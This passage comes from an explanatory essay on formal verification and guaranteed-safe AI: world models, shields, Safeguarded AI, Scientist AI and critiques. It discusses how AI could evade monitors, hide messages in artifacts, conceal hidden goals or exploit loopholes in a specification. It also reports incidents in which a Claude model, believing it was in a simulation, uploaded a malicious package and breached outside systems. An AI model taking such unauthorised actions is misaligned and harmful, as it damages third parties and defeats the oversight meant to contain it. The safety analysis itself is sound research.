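| 4 | Models formally verified as sound simplifications of physical laws | Logic, with neural networks linking human concepts to physical states | Fuzzing that adapts to the system's responses |
| 5 | None needed, because the specification covers all possible worlds | Written by AI in parts that people have audited | Fuzzing that also uses the system's internal states |
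| 6 | | Handwritten, for comprehensive properties | Tests that would eventually cover every input |
| 7 | | Everything people might want, in every context | The same, but trying the most worrying inputs first |
| 8 | | | The same, with a known limit on what remains untested |
| 9 | | | A sound upper bound on the probability of failure, which may be zero |
| 10 | | | The same, with a proof short enough for people to read |

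They set a threshold only for the verifier, which must be at level 8, 9 or 10 to give a strong guarantee. They consider level 9 enough for a formal proof, because people need to understand only the program that checks it. The 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis would be at level 9, and the proof about the tank is at level 10. When Claude turned fuzz tests of open-source libraries into proofs, the verification moved from around level 4 or 5 to level 9.

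The tank's specification is only at level 3. Its world model, which an engineer could write by hand, would be at level 4 or 5 on the paper's scale. The paper also allows a single system to mix levels. For example, a system could have a strong model of its sensors and a weaker one of the people around it.

A guarantee can include doubt about the world model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system that provably meets its specification for n steps will do so in reality with probability at least

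(1 − ε)ⁿ

Suppose the tank takes one step a minute and the chance of an inflow above 8 is one in a million at each step. A year has 525,600 minutes, so the proof guarantees only about a 59% chance that the tank stays safe for a whole year. The true chance would be much higher, because an unexpected inflow matters only when the tank is nearly full, but the proof doesn't establish this. If the chance of such an inflow were one in a billion, the guarantee would rise to about 99.95%.

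Dalrymple and colleagues therefore recommend watching, while the system runs, for signs that the model is wrong. If a sensor recorded an inflow of 9, a trustworthy backup could take over. They also suggest approving a system only for a limited time, which shortens the period the proof must cover.

### Is a world model simpler than an AI?

The framework is useful only if people can understand a world model better than they can understand the AI. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that an understandable world model may be much easier to build than an understandable policy (the procedure by which an AI chooses its actions) that performs well. For example, the rules of chess are much simpler than a policy that plays chess well, and the axioms of Euclidean geometry are simpler than a program that is good at proving theorems from them. Dalrymple and colleagues add that whether this holds is an empirical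 question, and the answer may differ between domains.

Dalrymple gave a further reason in a 2026 Cognitive Revolution interview, *Alignment with Awakening*. The best scientific theories are simple, whereas the best engineering designs, such as a graphics chip with billions of components, are too complicated for anyone to understand. A superintelligent AI's plan and the proof that the plan is safe might be equally complicated. But the proof would rest on scientific assumptions that people could just about understand. He imagines many thousands of scientists auditing these assumptions with help from AI.

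He also pointed out that a world model doesn't have to be a simulator. Nobody can predict the weather 15 years ahead, but it might still be possible to prove that the chance of three hurricanes at once is below 1%.

The interviewer, Nathan Labenz, was not sure this would help. To him it felt like "passing off my uncertainty from one place to another", from the AI to the world model. Shifting the uncertainty does help with the tank, because an engineer can measure the pipe and check that no more than 8 units can flow in. It helps much less if the world model is as hard to check as the AI.

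Chess is an unusually favorable example because people invented its rules and wrote them all down. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that even a perfect theory of physics would not reveal whether a molecule is toxic, because toxicity also depends on facts about human cells. Human behavior is even harder to model. The framework's proponents doubt that a model of it can be both understandable and highly accurate, because such a model would itself be an artificial general intelligence.

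The proposed solution is to treat people like the tank's inflow, by allowing a range of behavior and requiring a proof that covers all of it. This keeps the model simple, but it can leave the checker with nothing to approve. If cautious engineers widened the range of inflows to between 0 and 12, the fallback valve could no longer keep up, and no rule could guarantee that the limit would be met. Similarly, if the model allowed every conceivable human reaction to a message, the checker could approve almost no messages.

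Simple rules can also have consequences that are hard to work out, such as perfect play in chess. But the tank's checker has to look only one step ahead, because the fallback works from every permitted level.

Dalrymple and colleagues disagree that the world is too complex to model. They argue that an AI that could endanger humanity would need to carry out complicated plans reliably, which suggests that sufficiently accurate models are possible. This is plausible, but the AI's model might exist only as billions of numbers inside a neural network, where nobody could audit it. Their better argument is that every approach to safety makes assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit, so other people can challenge them.

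### What each proposal would prove

Several proposals use some version of this architecture. Safeguarded AI is a research program at the UK government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Scientist AI is a design from LawZero, a nonprofit that Bengio founded in Montreal in 2025. The others are shielding, a technique from reinforcement learning, and Tegmark and Omohundro's combination of proof-carrying code with provably compliant hardware.

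| Proposal | What somebody proves | When | If a check fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shielding | Every permitted action leaves a safe action available at the next step | Before the agent acts | The shield substitutes a safe action |
| Proof-carrying code | The program meets its specification on every run | Before the program runs | The program does not run |
| Provably compliant hardware | The device meets its specification and reveals tampering | Before anyone relies on the device | The device can erase its secret keys |
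| Safeguarded AI | The AI's output, or a controller together with its backup, meets a specification relative to a world model | Before deployment | The output stays in its container, or the backup takes over |
| Scientist AI | Training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor, under certain assumptions | Before deployment | A guardrail withholds the answer |

### Shields and backup controllers

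A reinforcement learning agent learns by trial and error, which is a problem if an error could injure someone. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2018), Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues proposed adding a shield that works during training as well as afterwards. The shield either gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from or corrects an unsafe choice before it takes effect.

An algorithm can compute the shield from a specification and a model of the surroundings. It starts with W₀, the set of all states that the specification permits, and repeatedly removes states from which no action is certain to keep the system in the set:

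Wₖ₊₁ = { x in Wₖ : ∃u ∀d [ x′ is in Wₖ ] }

When a pass removes nothing, the remaining states are those from which the system can stay safe forever. The shield then permits only actions that are certain to keep the system in those states.

For the tank with a drain of 10 units, the first pass removes nothing, so every level up to 100 is recoverable. If no outlet could drain more than 6 units per step, the level could rise by 2 per step whatever anyone did. The first pass would then remove all levels above 98, the second would remove those above 96, and after 51 passes none would be left. The builder would have proof, before installing the valve, that no controller, however intelligent, could guarantee that the level stays within the limit.

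Alshiekh and colleagues demonstrated shields on small simulated tasks such as a version of Pac-Man. The basic algorithm has to consider every state in its model of the environment, so that model must be small or leave out most details. Nobody has a suitable model of a general-purpose AI assistant's environment.

Control engineers had used a similar arrangement since the 1990s, in which a simple backup controller takes over from a complex one while the system can still recover. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the ARIA program's revised thesis of May 2026, includes the same arrangement among its intended applications. A single certificate would cover the combined behavior of a main controller, a runtime monitor and a backup controller.

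The thesis also explains how AI might find certificates for systems much more complicated than a tank. One classic kind is a Lyapunov function, a quantity that keeps falling until the system settles into a safe condition. Under the fallback valve, the tank's level is one such quantity, because it drops by at least 2 per step until the tank is nearly empty. People may be unable to write down a Lyapunov function for a power grid, but a neural network could learn one. A small trusted checker would then test whether the learned function has the required property.

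### Proofs about code and hardware

With proof-carrying code, all the checking happens before the program runs. George Necula and Peter Lee developed the idea in the 1990s for computers that have to run code from an untrusted source. The source supplies a proof that the code follows the computer's safety rules, and the computer checks the proof. Because the proof covers every possible run, the computer doesn't need to monitor the program for the properties that were proved.

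Tegmark and Omohundro want powerful AI to write both the code and the proof. Unlike the tank's planner, which keeps making proposals for as long as the system runs, this untrusted AI can be switched off once it has written the verified controller.

A proof about code still depends on the hardware. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of the hardware. Tegmark and Omohundro therefore want to start with simple physical parts, such as sensors, memory devices and processors, and prove from the laws of physics that each meets its specification. They also want each part to reveal any failure or tampering, for example by erasing its secret keys. Engineers could then combine the parts into larger devices, using the proofs about the parts to prove that the larger devices meet their specifications.

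Some of the suggested devices would be useful well before anyone builds a complete system. Examples include a DNA synthesizer that provably can't make certain pathogens, and AI chips that work only in a permitted place or stop working after a set time. These have simple specifications and don't need a model of the whole world, although somebody would have to decide which DNA sequences are dangerous.

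By late 2026, Claude's proofs that open-source libraries can't crash had shown that the software half of the plan was practical for limited properties. Hardware with proofs that extend down to physics was still a proposal.

### Safeguarded AI

Dalrymple designed Safeguarded AI and directed it until 2026. In the interview, he compared unsafe AI to uranium, which people can use if they build a suitable containment vessel. The AI works inside a container and produces an artifact, such as a program or a small neural network that does only one thing. It must also prove that the artifact meets certain criteria. Only the artifact leaves the container, and only after a checker accepts the proof.

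A dangerous AI might still hide something in an artifact that meets the specification, such as a secret message engraved in the design of a face mask. Dalrymple proposes making the specification so detailed that only one design satisfies it. It would list requirements for cost, weight and efficiency, then perhaps 50 ranked tie-breakers, such as the smoothest shape. The AI would have to prove that no other design is as good, so it could choose only whether to answer.

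This nearly closes the channel that a guest program in the interpreter could use to spell out messages with "yes" and "no", but it is also very restrictive. Dalrymple estimates that tasks with specifications of this kind generate 5% to 12% of GDP. He thinks the approach is technically feasible but much less productive than unrestricted AI.

The program's aims have changed considerably since early 2024, when the original goal was to show that frontier AI could be economically valuable in safety-critical work under mathematical guarantees. Showing this was meant to help build a consensus that people should deploy powerful AI only through verifiable "gatekeepers". ARIA backed the program with £59 million.

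In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (November 2025), Dalrymple explained that he had stopped a competition to fund a specialized machine-learning team because frontier models were improving faster than he had expected and would probably soon have the necessary skills anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million it had reserved for this work into tools for modeling and proof.

In the revised thesis, Nora Ammann, now the program's director, writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the program now concentrates on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. Dalrymple, now a technical advisor, favored demonstrating a formally verified firewall that would protect connections between parts of critical infrastructure. According to the program's web page, *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA also dropped a planned second round of funding for physical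 applications, though existing projects would continue.

Dalrymple's own views have changed even more. From 2022 to 2025, he assumed that once a safe method existed, governments would require everyone with enough computing power to use it or an equivalent. He no longer considers this politically feasible, partly because China reportedly has a project to overcome its dependence on foreign chipmaking machines. He now expects some AI systems to go rogue but many more to be aligned with human interests. Formal tools would let the aligned systems prove things to each other and cooperate against the rogue ones.

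He puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at less than 5%, down from more than 70% in 2022. His estimate rests largely on long conversations with recent models, evidence he admits he can't pass on to others. His optimism is therefore a weak reason for other people to worry less. It removes the original plan for getting everyone to adopt the containment method, but doesn't affect whether the method would work.

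The strongest practical evidence that Ammann cites comes from HACMS, an older American program. Formally verified components, including seL4, withstood sustained attacks by professional testers on real systems, one of them a crewed helicopter. Safeguarded AI itself had produced mainly theory by the 2026 interview. Dalrymple said that no world-modeling tools were available to try yet, and that Kolm, a database for building and checking very large proofs, was at an early stage. He expected useful tools at the end of 2027, when Safeguarded AI is due to finish.

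One funded team had also interviewed more than 80 people who work in biopharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes involved. These models are much narrower than a model of the world, but the method has the best chance in this kind of domain.

### Scientist AI

Bengio's proposal is for cases where nobody can write the world model by hand. A trained neural network would estimate the probability that a proposed action causes harm, and a guardrail would block the action if the estimate was too high. But this network might have hidden goals of its own and deliberately underestimate some harms.

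*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a training method meant to prevent this. The training data distinguishes "someone claimed X" from "X is true", so the network learns to explain what people write instead of imitating them. Training also never rewards the network for its predictions' effects on the world, so the network gets no direct incentive to manipulate anyone.

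The guardrail compares the risk of giving an answer with the risk of withholding it. It converts each probability p to log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), and blocks the answer if the difference exceeds a threshold. Suppose the predictor estimates the chance of some harm at 1% if the system answers and 0.1% if it doesn't. The odds are about ten times higher with the answer, so the log-odds differ by about 2.3. If the threshold is 1, the system withholds the answer and can switch to a safe fallback.

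So far this is the tank's checker with an estimate in place of the inequality. What Bengio and colleagues prove is a limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor, meaning one that would make some serious harm too likely even behind the guardrail:

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

The definition of R groups all possible predictors by how far their answers are from the ideal ones. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group, before training has favored some predictors over others. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply this share. If R were one in a trillion and C were 1,000, the chance of getting a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a billion.

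The inequality is simple, but showing that C and R are small is difficult. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because a harmful plan would require the predictor to underestimate risks in a coordinated way across many questions, which is very unlikely by chance. They expect C to be modest because training contains no signal that favors such plans. Both arguments are reasonable, but neither is a measurement of a real network. Training can also favor something nobody deliberately rewarded, and the theorem assumes a limit on this instead of proving one.

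The guarantee is also deliberately narrow. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) explains that it doesn't cover misuse, honest mistakes or larger agents built around the predictor. The guardrail could therefore approve a disastrous action because the predictor lacked the relevant data. Bengio and colleagues also specify what the step that labels claims and facts must achieve, but don't give a finished algorithm for it.

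A related paper listed by Mila, the Montreal institute where LawZero began, deals with uncertainty about which description of the world is correct. It derives limits on the probability of harm by searching for cautious hypotheses that are still plausible given the data. For the tank, this would mean preparing for the largest inflow that is still plausible. The paper leaves open how to turn these limits into a practical guardrail.

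Scientist AI would give up the proof about each action but could consider a much wider range of harms. Dalrymple and colleagues place this kind of world model at level 2 in the framework, or at level 4 if it passes further checks. LawZero (2026) announced in September that Canada and Germany would provide up to 300 million Canadian dollars for this work. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check*, LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, beginning with a guardrail for other companies' AI systems.

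## What can go wrong when the proof is correct?

A safety proof about the real world is always conditional. Let M be everything the proof assumes about the world and the machine, S the specification, and G what people actually want, such as nobody getting hurt. People can rely on the system if three things hold:

1. M is true.
2. If M is true, S is true.
3. If S is true, G is true.

The proof establishes only that the system meets its specification within the model. Suppose the model of a water tank assumes that at most 8 units flow in per step. If 12 units flow in, the tank can overflow even though the proof is correct. The tank could also stay within its limit while the water it releases floods a road, because the specification covers only the level in the tank.

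In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a popular software-testing tool, argues that adding a world model and a specification only shifts the safety problem, because somebody still has to show that the model matches reality closely enough.

### Small errors over many steps

The bound (1 − ε)ⁿ from Dalrymple and colleagues quantifies the first condition. It shrinks as n grows because the world model has to be right at all n steps, each with a chance of error of up to ε.

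If ε is 0.0001, the results are:

- for 100 steps, 0.9999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.990
- for 10,000 steps, 0.9999^10,000 ≈ 0.368

Over 10,000 steps, the guarantee falls from 99% to about 37%, although neither the proof nor the model has changed. To keep it at 99%, the builder would need an ε of about one in a million.

Somebody has to measure ε, usually by going back to testing. Dalrymple and colleagues note that if a self-driving car covers a million miles without a test driver stepping in, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. But a car with exactly that rate would still have a 37% chance of doing the same. Ruling out that rate with 95% confidence takes about three million miles without a failure. Even then, the result applies only while conditions stay the same. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of human drivers becoming more aggressive around self-driving cars once they are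 used to them.

A more serious problem is that ε may depend on what the AI does. The proof about the tank holds even if the planner is trying to cause a flood, but only if the planner can affect the water solely through the outlet. If it can also open a valve upstream, it can produce an inflow of 9 at any time, and records of past inflows can't be used to predict how often that will happen.

Großmann also points out that even a tiny failure rate produces many failures when people use a system millions of times. If 10,000 copies of one design are running, n must include the steps of all of them. With ε at 0.0001, the guaranteed probability that every copy gets through a single step is only 37%.

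### Unknown starting conditions and unpredictable people

A correct theory of how things change isn't enough to predict what will happen, because the result also depends on the starting state. Builders rarely know that state exactly, but they can often limit how wrong they are. Suppose the tank's gauge may be off by up to 3 units in either direction. If it reads r, the true level could be as high as r + 3, so the checker must require r + 3 + 8 − u ≤ 100. The acceptance rule becomes

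u ≥ r − 89

At a reading of 95, the planner now has to release at least 6 units instead of 3. The builder has accepted tighter limits on the planner in exchange for a guarantee that doesn't require the exact level. If the gauge sticks at 50, though, the error exceeds 3 units and the guarantee no longer holds.

The same goes for a model that allows a range of human behavior. The range has to include whatever people really do, though nobody has to know how likely each behavior is.

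Some of the relevant facts may not exist yet. In one of Großmann's examples, an AI helps a drug company improve the way a protein binds to its target, which is harmless given everything known at the time. Later a new pathogen appears that relies on almost the same kind of binding, and the work becomes useful for making a weapon.

A system can also change the behavior its model describes. Großmann cites research by Ensign and colleagues on software that predicts where crime will happen. Sending more police to an area leads to more recorded crime there, so the software recommends sending still more police. This can happen even if the records accurately reflect the crime rate wherever the police go. A model that treated crime records as independent of the software's advice could be accurate on the first day and badly wrong a year later.

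### A simulation that was connected to the internet

In 2026, a false assumption about an AI's surroundings had real consequences. No formal proof was involved, but one could easily have contained the same mistake.

Anthropic's September 2026 assessment describes four incidents in which Claude models broke into outside systems during tests of their hacking skills. Each model was told it was in a simulation without internet access, but someone had misconfigured the tests and left the connection open. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public source of most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used a password or key that one of them leaked to enter a security company's database.

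Suppose someone had proved that nothing the models did in the test could reach an outside system. The proof would have been correct, but it would have assumed that the test had no outside connection, and that was false from the first step. Approving the system for only a short time would not have helped much, because a short run only limits errors that develop along the way.

Anthropic reported in July that the incidents were closer to operational failures, because the models appeared to believe that their targets were part of the simulation. It revised this in September, after researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 transcript with clearer evidence that the targets were real. The model usually continued the attack, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on and had been reckless about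 possible harm, which means the isolation failed with an AI that needed it.

The case is also relevant to a common safeguard, monitoring for signs that the world model is wrong. Anthropic's new live monitors, which can block actions, reliably caught this kind of behavior in tests. But another monitor, which reviews a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led it to classify the environment as simulated. A monitor that checks an assumption needs evidence independent of the model's reasoning, such as a direct test of the network connection.

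### Attacks from below the software

A proof about software usually assumes that memory keeps whatever the program stores in it. An attack called Rowhammer breaks this assumption by accessing certain memory cells so often that electrical disturbance flips bits in neighboring cells, which the attacking program may have no permission to change. Attackers can use this to steal secret keys, and they have broken into formally verified systems through physical weaknesses of this kind.

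The lift controller with a flag shows how this can make a system unsafe even when the proof is correct. While the motor is running, the flag is up, and the door can't open because Open requires the flag to be down. If a physical disturbance flips the flag, the door can open on a moving lift. The proof covered all five kinds of step, but not the flag flipping by itself. A builder could add that step to the model, and the proof would then fail, exposing the problem. A mechanical switch that cuts the motor's power whenever the door is open would restore the guarantee without relying on the flag, as long as the switch worked.

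Rounding can cause a similar mismatch. Hatfield-Dodds warns that some proofs about neural networks assume computers calculate with real numbers, which they don't. Computers round their results, so a network that provably never exceeds 1 in exact arithmetic might output slightly more than 1 in practice. The two-neuron network had a limit of 1.5, which leaves plenty of room for rounding.

A software proof leaves out more than hardware. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, a 2024 critique on LessWrong, Andrew Dickson discusses the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Its engineers used a verification tool to rule out failures caused by bugs in the landing software. The tool did not guarantee that the transistors would work or that the landing would succeed. Dickson reports that about half of all Mars missions have failed and that software accounts for about 20%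 of the risk. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from about 50% to 40%.

### When the specification is wrong

Suppose the specification for a chatbot is that it never gives harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on who follows it and what happens next, so the proof would need a very detailed world model. Dalrymple and colleagues also point out that "harm" is a vague predicate, with borderline cases on which people disagree. For example, people may disagree about whether a chatbot harms a tenant by helping a landlord write a lawful eviction notice. A formal specification has to classify each such case as harmful or not. A proof then guarantees that the chatbot conforms to that classification, which may not reassure people who disagree with it.

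Another option is to require that the AI never give advice it believes to be harmful, but this needs a reliable way to find out what the AI believes. The Mythos 5 case shows how hard that is. The model repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, and Anthropic later decided that it should not have relied on those statements alone.

Builders could also learn the specification from examples of human choices, but different goals can explain the same choices. Someone who always carries an umbrella may want to stay dry or may just like the umbrella. Dalrymple and colleagues note that for most kinds of data, even an unlimited amount would not remove this ambiguity.

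Builders often replace a vague goal with a proxy, something easier to define and measure that usually correlates with the goal. The proxy becomes less reliable once a system optimizes it, a problem known as Goodhart's law. Suppose a million plans satisfy the specification, but ten of them are harmful in a way the specification doesn't rule out. An AI that picked a plan at random would choose a harmful one about once in 100,000 times. But if the harmful plans are also the cheapest, because they save money on something people care about that the specification left out, an AI that looks for the cheapest approved plan will choose a harmful one every time. Großmann cites an experiment by Gao and colleagues in which stronger optimization of a proxy at first improved the results people wanted, then made them worse.

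One precaution is to use only specifications that a system can satisfy completely, as Dalrymple and colleagues require of safety specifications. A system told to "keep the level at or below 100" has no reason to do more once the level is low enough, while one told to "make as much money as possible" always has a reason to do more. This precaution removes the pressure to push the specification itself to extremes, but an AI with some other goal, such as low cost, can still search for loopholes.

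Specifications can also go out of date. Großmann argues that AI systems may change the values people use to judge them, for example by making people more willing to let AI act on its own. A proof based on the original specification would still be correct, but might no longer guarantee what people want.

### Dickson's critique and Omohundro's replies

Dickson concludes more broadly that formal verification won't soon provide strong guarantees against the most serious AI threats. He makes five main claims, and Omohundro replied at length.

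Dickson first argues that proofs are about symbols, not the physical world. He writes that people will at best get guarantees about rough approximations over short periods, and he cites self-driving cars, which have attracted huge investment but don't come with proofs that they won't crash. Omohundro replies that engineers' models are much better than rough approximations, since some bridges have stood for hundreds of years. He adds that an AI could design a bridge and prove that it follows every engineering rule. The history of bridge building gives Omohundro some support. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but better theory later reduced the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade.

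But those rules are for engineers who want the bridge to stand. An AI trying to make it fall could search for a design that obeyed every rule and still had a fatal weakness. The rules can also fail to cover ordinary accidents. Omohundro discusses the Francis Scott Key Bridge in Baltimore, which collapsed in 2024 after a container ship lost power and hit it, killing six people. A proof that the bridge met its design rules would have helped only if the rules had required it to survive such a collision.

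Dickson next argues that the worst threats are too complex to model. To prove that a new virus is harmless, he writes, someone would have to simulate years of its effects on a human body. In 2022 the leading simulation covered 20 minutes of one very simple cell's life, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Omohundro replied that he wants a much simpler guarantee. A DNA synthesizer would make only sequences that an authority had approved with a digital signature, and the proof would show that nobody could make the machine ignore this rule. This works like the interpreter with a fixed list of approved messages. The rule avoids the need for simulation, but the biologists who approve sequences can still make mistakes, and the machine can't make a new sequence until they have examined it.

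His third claim is that even a perfect model would need data that nobody can collect. Google researchers spent years mapping one-millionth of a human brain, which took 1.4 petabytes of data. Omohundro's answer to a similar objection was that a proof doesn't have to simulate anything. His example is a weight on a spring. If the weight has mass m, speed v and distance x from its resting point, and the spring has stiffness k, then without friction the total energy never changes:

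½mv² + ½kx² = E

The first term can't be negative, so x can never exceed √(2E/k). An upper limit on the energy therefore limits the movement forever, even if nobody knows where the weight started. This is a good reply wherever someone can find such an invariant. Nobody has found one that separates dangerous viruses from harmless ones, or safe thoughts from unsafe ones in a brain.

Dickson also doubted that AI would help in time. He expected it to get better at proving theorems, but not to solve the problems of modeling and specification before superintelligence arrived. Omohundro called this the biggest challenge, but predicted rapid progress in AI that writes proofs and translates textbooks into formal language. He was right about proofs, as the Riemann hypothesis and the verified open-source libraries showed in 2026. Modeling has so far gone more slowly, as Dickson expected, and the Safeguarded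 AI program still had no world-modeling tools for people to try that year.

The last claim is that the machine on the bench is the one the proof describes. Even if a proof about a DNA synthesizer is correct, the one a buyer receives might have a manufacturing defect or a hidden back door. With a chatbot on a distant server, the user can't inspect anything. Dickson concludes that such proofs would require constant physical inspections. Omohundro's solution is the key-erasing hardware that he and Tegmark proposed, since a valid signature would show that the device is still intact. This could replace many repeat inspections, but someone would still have to check that the device was built correctly and received its keys honestly.

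Much of the disagreement between Omohundro and Dickson comes from having different guarantees in mind. Omohundro wrote that he mainly wants proofs for mundane things, such as software without security holes, and not for deciding which DNA is safe or finding bad thoughts in a neural network. Dickson's objections are strong against the wider ambitions of Tegmark and Omohundro's 2023 paper, such as bots that can't manipulate the media without proof that they are human, but much weaker against a synthesizer that checks signatures.

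### Accurate but inexact models

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) defends the wider framework against Dickson and Hatfield-Dodds. It mainly argues that a world model has to be accurate but doesn't have to be exact, much as the tank's model gives only a range for the inflow. It also argues that certainty and mere estimates aren't the only options, because someone can prove, for example, that the probability of a failure is at most 1%.

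Whether a 1% chance of failure is acceptable depends on who is trying to cause the failure. Dickson considers such a figure much less interesting than a complete guarantee when the danger is a synthesizer making a pathogen. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, someone who can try 100 times has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

The article's example of a useful simplification comes from a table-tennis robot built by Google DeepMind. Its designers trained it in a simulation, and the hardest part to simulate was the contact between the ball and the soft rubber of the bat. They approximated the rubber with three extra springs, which was good enough for the robot to beat most people. The article acknowledges that nobody had proved a limit on the error of this approximation. The robot is therefore evidence that simple models can support good performance, but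 not that they can support guarantees.

To deal with such errors, the article also recommends a monitor and a cautious backup. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* called it "risible" to claim that anyone could build models that were both sound and useful, and added that a real guarantee would make monitoring pointless.

The second objection is mistaken, because the guarantee is conditional and the monitor checks the condition. But the monitor has to detect the error while the backup can still prevent harm. If a sensor detects an inflow of 9 when the tank's level is 50, there is plenty of time. If an AI has already released a pathogen, switching to a backup won't undo the release. The tank's model is both sound and useful, but nobody has shown that a model of human society could be both.

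### A provably safe car

*Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars* (2024) tries to show that useful guarantees are possible even on ordinary roads. It proposes a car with a verified operating-system kernel, sensors with known failure rates, and simple verified code that stops a neural network from breaking formal driving rules. The rules come from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, which defines what a car must do to avoid causing an accident.

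A simplified rule for following another car shows how such a guarantee works. Suppose both cars are traveling at speed v. The front car can slow down at a rate of at most a, and the rear car reacts after time t and then slows down at rate b, which is no greater than a. The rear car avoids a collision if the gap is larger than

vt + v²/(2b) − v²/(2a)

If two cars are both traveling at 30 meters per second and braking at 8 meters per second squared, and the rear car takes half a second to react, the formula gives a minimum following distance of 15 meters. If worn tires limit the rear car's braking to 5 meters per second squared, the minimum is almost 49 meters. A car that keeps a distance of 20 meters is provably safe in the first case and can crash in the second. The software can't determine which case applies unless someone measures the tires.

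The estimated rate at which two sensors fail together also depends on an assumption. If a camera and a radar each miss one pedestrian in 1,000, and their failures are independent, both miss the same pedestrian only one time in a million. But suppose they fail only in fog, 1% of pedestrians appear in fog, and each sensor independently misses one in ten of those pedestrians. Each sensor still misses one pedestrian in 1,000 overall, but both miss the same pedestrian one time in 10,000. This is a hundred times the rate calculated by assuming independent failures, even though each sensor's individual rate is correct.

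The article's central claim was originally that if everyone followed the rules, the cars would have accidents only when their sensors were wrong. It was later edited to say that the cars would *cause* accidents only then. The edited version also excludes pedestrians who jump out where the car can't avoid them, other illegal acts, lightning and meteors, and allows for a small remaining probability of failure.

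These corrections are sensible, but they make the guarantee less useful to a passenger, who wants to avoid being hurt, not just to avoid blame. The author accepts this because no car can prevent a reckless driver from hitting it, and we call people safe drivers on the same basis. This standard is harder to apply to the most dangerous uses of AI. The article points out that an AI that explained how to make a biological weapon would not have caused the attack itself, so its rules would also have to forbid helping with an attack.

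### Does it help to make the assumptions explicit?

Supporters of guaranteed safe AI reply that every safety method relies on assumptions, and that theirs at least makes them explicit. They're right that other methods rely on assumptions too. Someone who tests a car, for example, assumes that future roads will be like the test roads. But a proof depends more on what people have thought of, because it can't reveal a danger that its model leaves out. A test takes place in the real world, so it can reveal a problem that nobody had imagined, such as the effect of worn tires.

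The second half is only partly true. The proof about the lift stated its five kinds of step explicitly, but not the assumption that memory never changes by itself. That assumption came from an omission in the model, and a proof checker doesn't list omissions. The self-driving car article had the same problem until its author added the exceptions.

Even so, a proof makes the search for mistakes easier. If the tank overflows despite a correct proof, the inflow exceeded 8, the fallback valve failed, or some other assumption about the machinery was false. Investigators don't have to wonder whether the planner found a sequence of outflows that nobody had considered. Before an accident, engineers can use the same assumptions to decide what to measure.

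Hatfield-Dodds would prefer people to spend their time on threat modeling, which means listing what could go wrong and asking why it would or wouldn't be a problem. A proof requires much of the same work, since somebody has to decide which dangers to include in the model. Unlike a list, it also rules out every combination of the modeled events that would violate the specification, including combinations nobody thought of. This is very useful when the assumptions are few and easy to check. An engineer can check the assumptions about the tank with a flow meter and a stopwatch, but nobody knows how to write a complete list of assumptions for an AI that gives advice to millions of people.

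## Does a safety proof still hold after the system changes itself?

A proof about one version of a program doesn't automatically apply to the next, which matters because people may want an advanced AI to improve its own code. Gumbau Mezquita argues that this defeats any attempt to rely on a single proved design. He accepts that people can verify a fixed system at one moment, but claims that no general AI can be guaranteed to stay safe as it changes.

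### The theorem about persistence

He describes self-modification as a function Φ from programs to programs. If x₀ is the first version, the later ones are x₁ = Φ(x₀), x₂ = Φ(x₁) and so on. Some algorithm must compute Φ and always finish. His Theorem 7 is that no algorithm can decide, for every program x, whether one step of Φ leaves x's safety status unchanged. It assumes three things:

- If two programs compute the same function, so do their successors.
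- A program that never returns anything counts as unsafe, and so does its successor.
- At least one safe program has an unsafe successor.

For example, take programs that receive and return whole numbers, and call a program safe if it always returns a number above zero. Let Φ produce a new program that runs the old one and adds 1 to its answer, except that it returns 0 if the old answer was 5. The program that always returns 5 is safe, but its successor always returns 0, so it is unsafe.

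For any program T, we can write a program B that, given n, runs T for n steps. B returns 5 if T has stopped by then and 10 if it hasn't, so B is safe either way. But B's successor returns 0 for some n if and only if T eventually stops. An algorithm that could tell which safe programs have safe successors would therefore solve the halting problem. Gumbau Mezquita's own proof is more general and applies Rice's theorem to the property of keeping the same safety status.

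From this he concludes that one must choose between safety and generality. He writes that an algorithm can certify that a system will stay safe only if the system eventually stops changing what it computes, and that a system that has stopped changing is no longer general.

This doesn't follow from the theorem. Suppose we apply the same Φ to the program that always returns 10. Its successors always return 11, 12, 13 and so on, so the changes never stop and every version computes a different function. Yet every version is safe, by the invariant "the program always returns at least 10". The invariant is true at the start, and adding 1 preserves it because the exception for 5 never applies. Theorem 7 holds for this Φ, but it only rules out an algorithm that works for every starting program, and a builder can choose the starting program.

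### A planner that can change and a checker that can't

In the water tank example, the checker keeps the level at or below 100. At level x, it accepts the planner's proposed outflow u only if u ≥ x − 92, and otherwise opens the fallback valve. Suppose the planner can rewrite itself at any time and in any way, even into a program that never finishes. If no proposal arrives in time, the checker treats this as a rejection and opens the valve.

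| Step | Effect | Why the level is still at most 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | The planner's outflow u takes effect | x + 8 − u ≤ 100 |
| Reject | The fallback valve drains 10 units | At most 8 units flow in, so the level doesn't rise |
| Rewrite | The planner's code becomes any other code | The level doesn't change |

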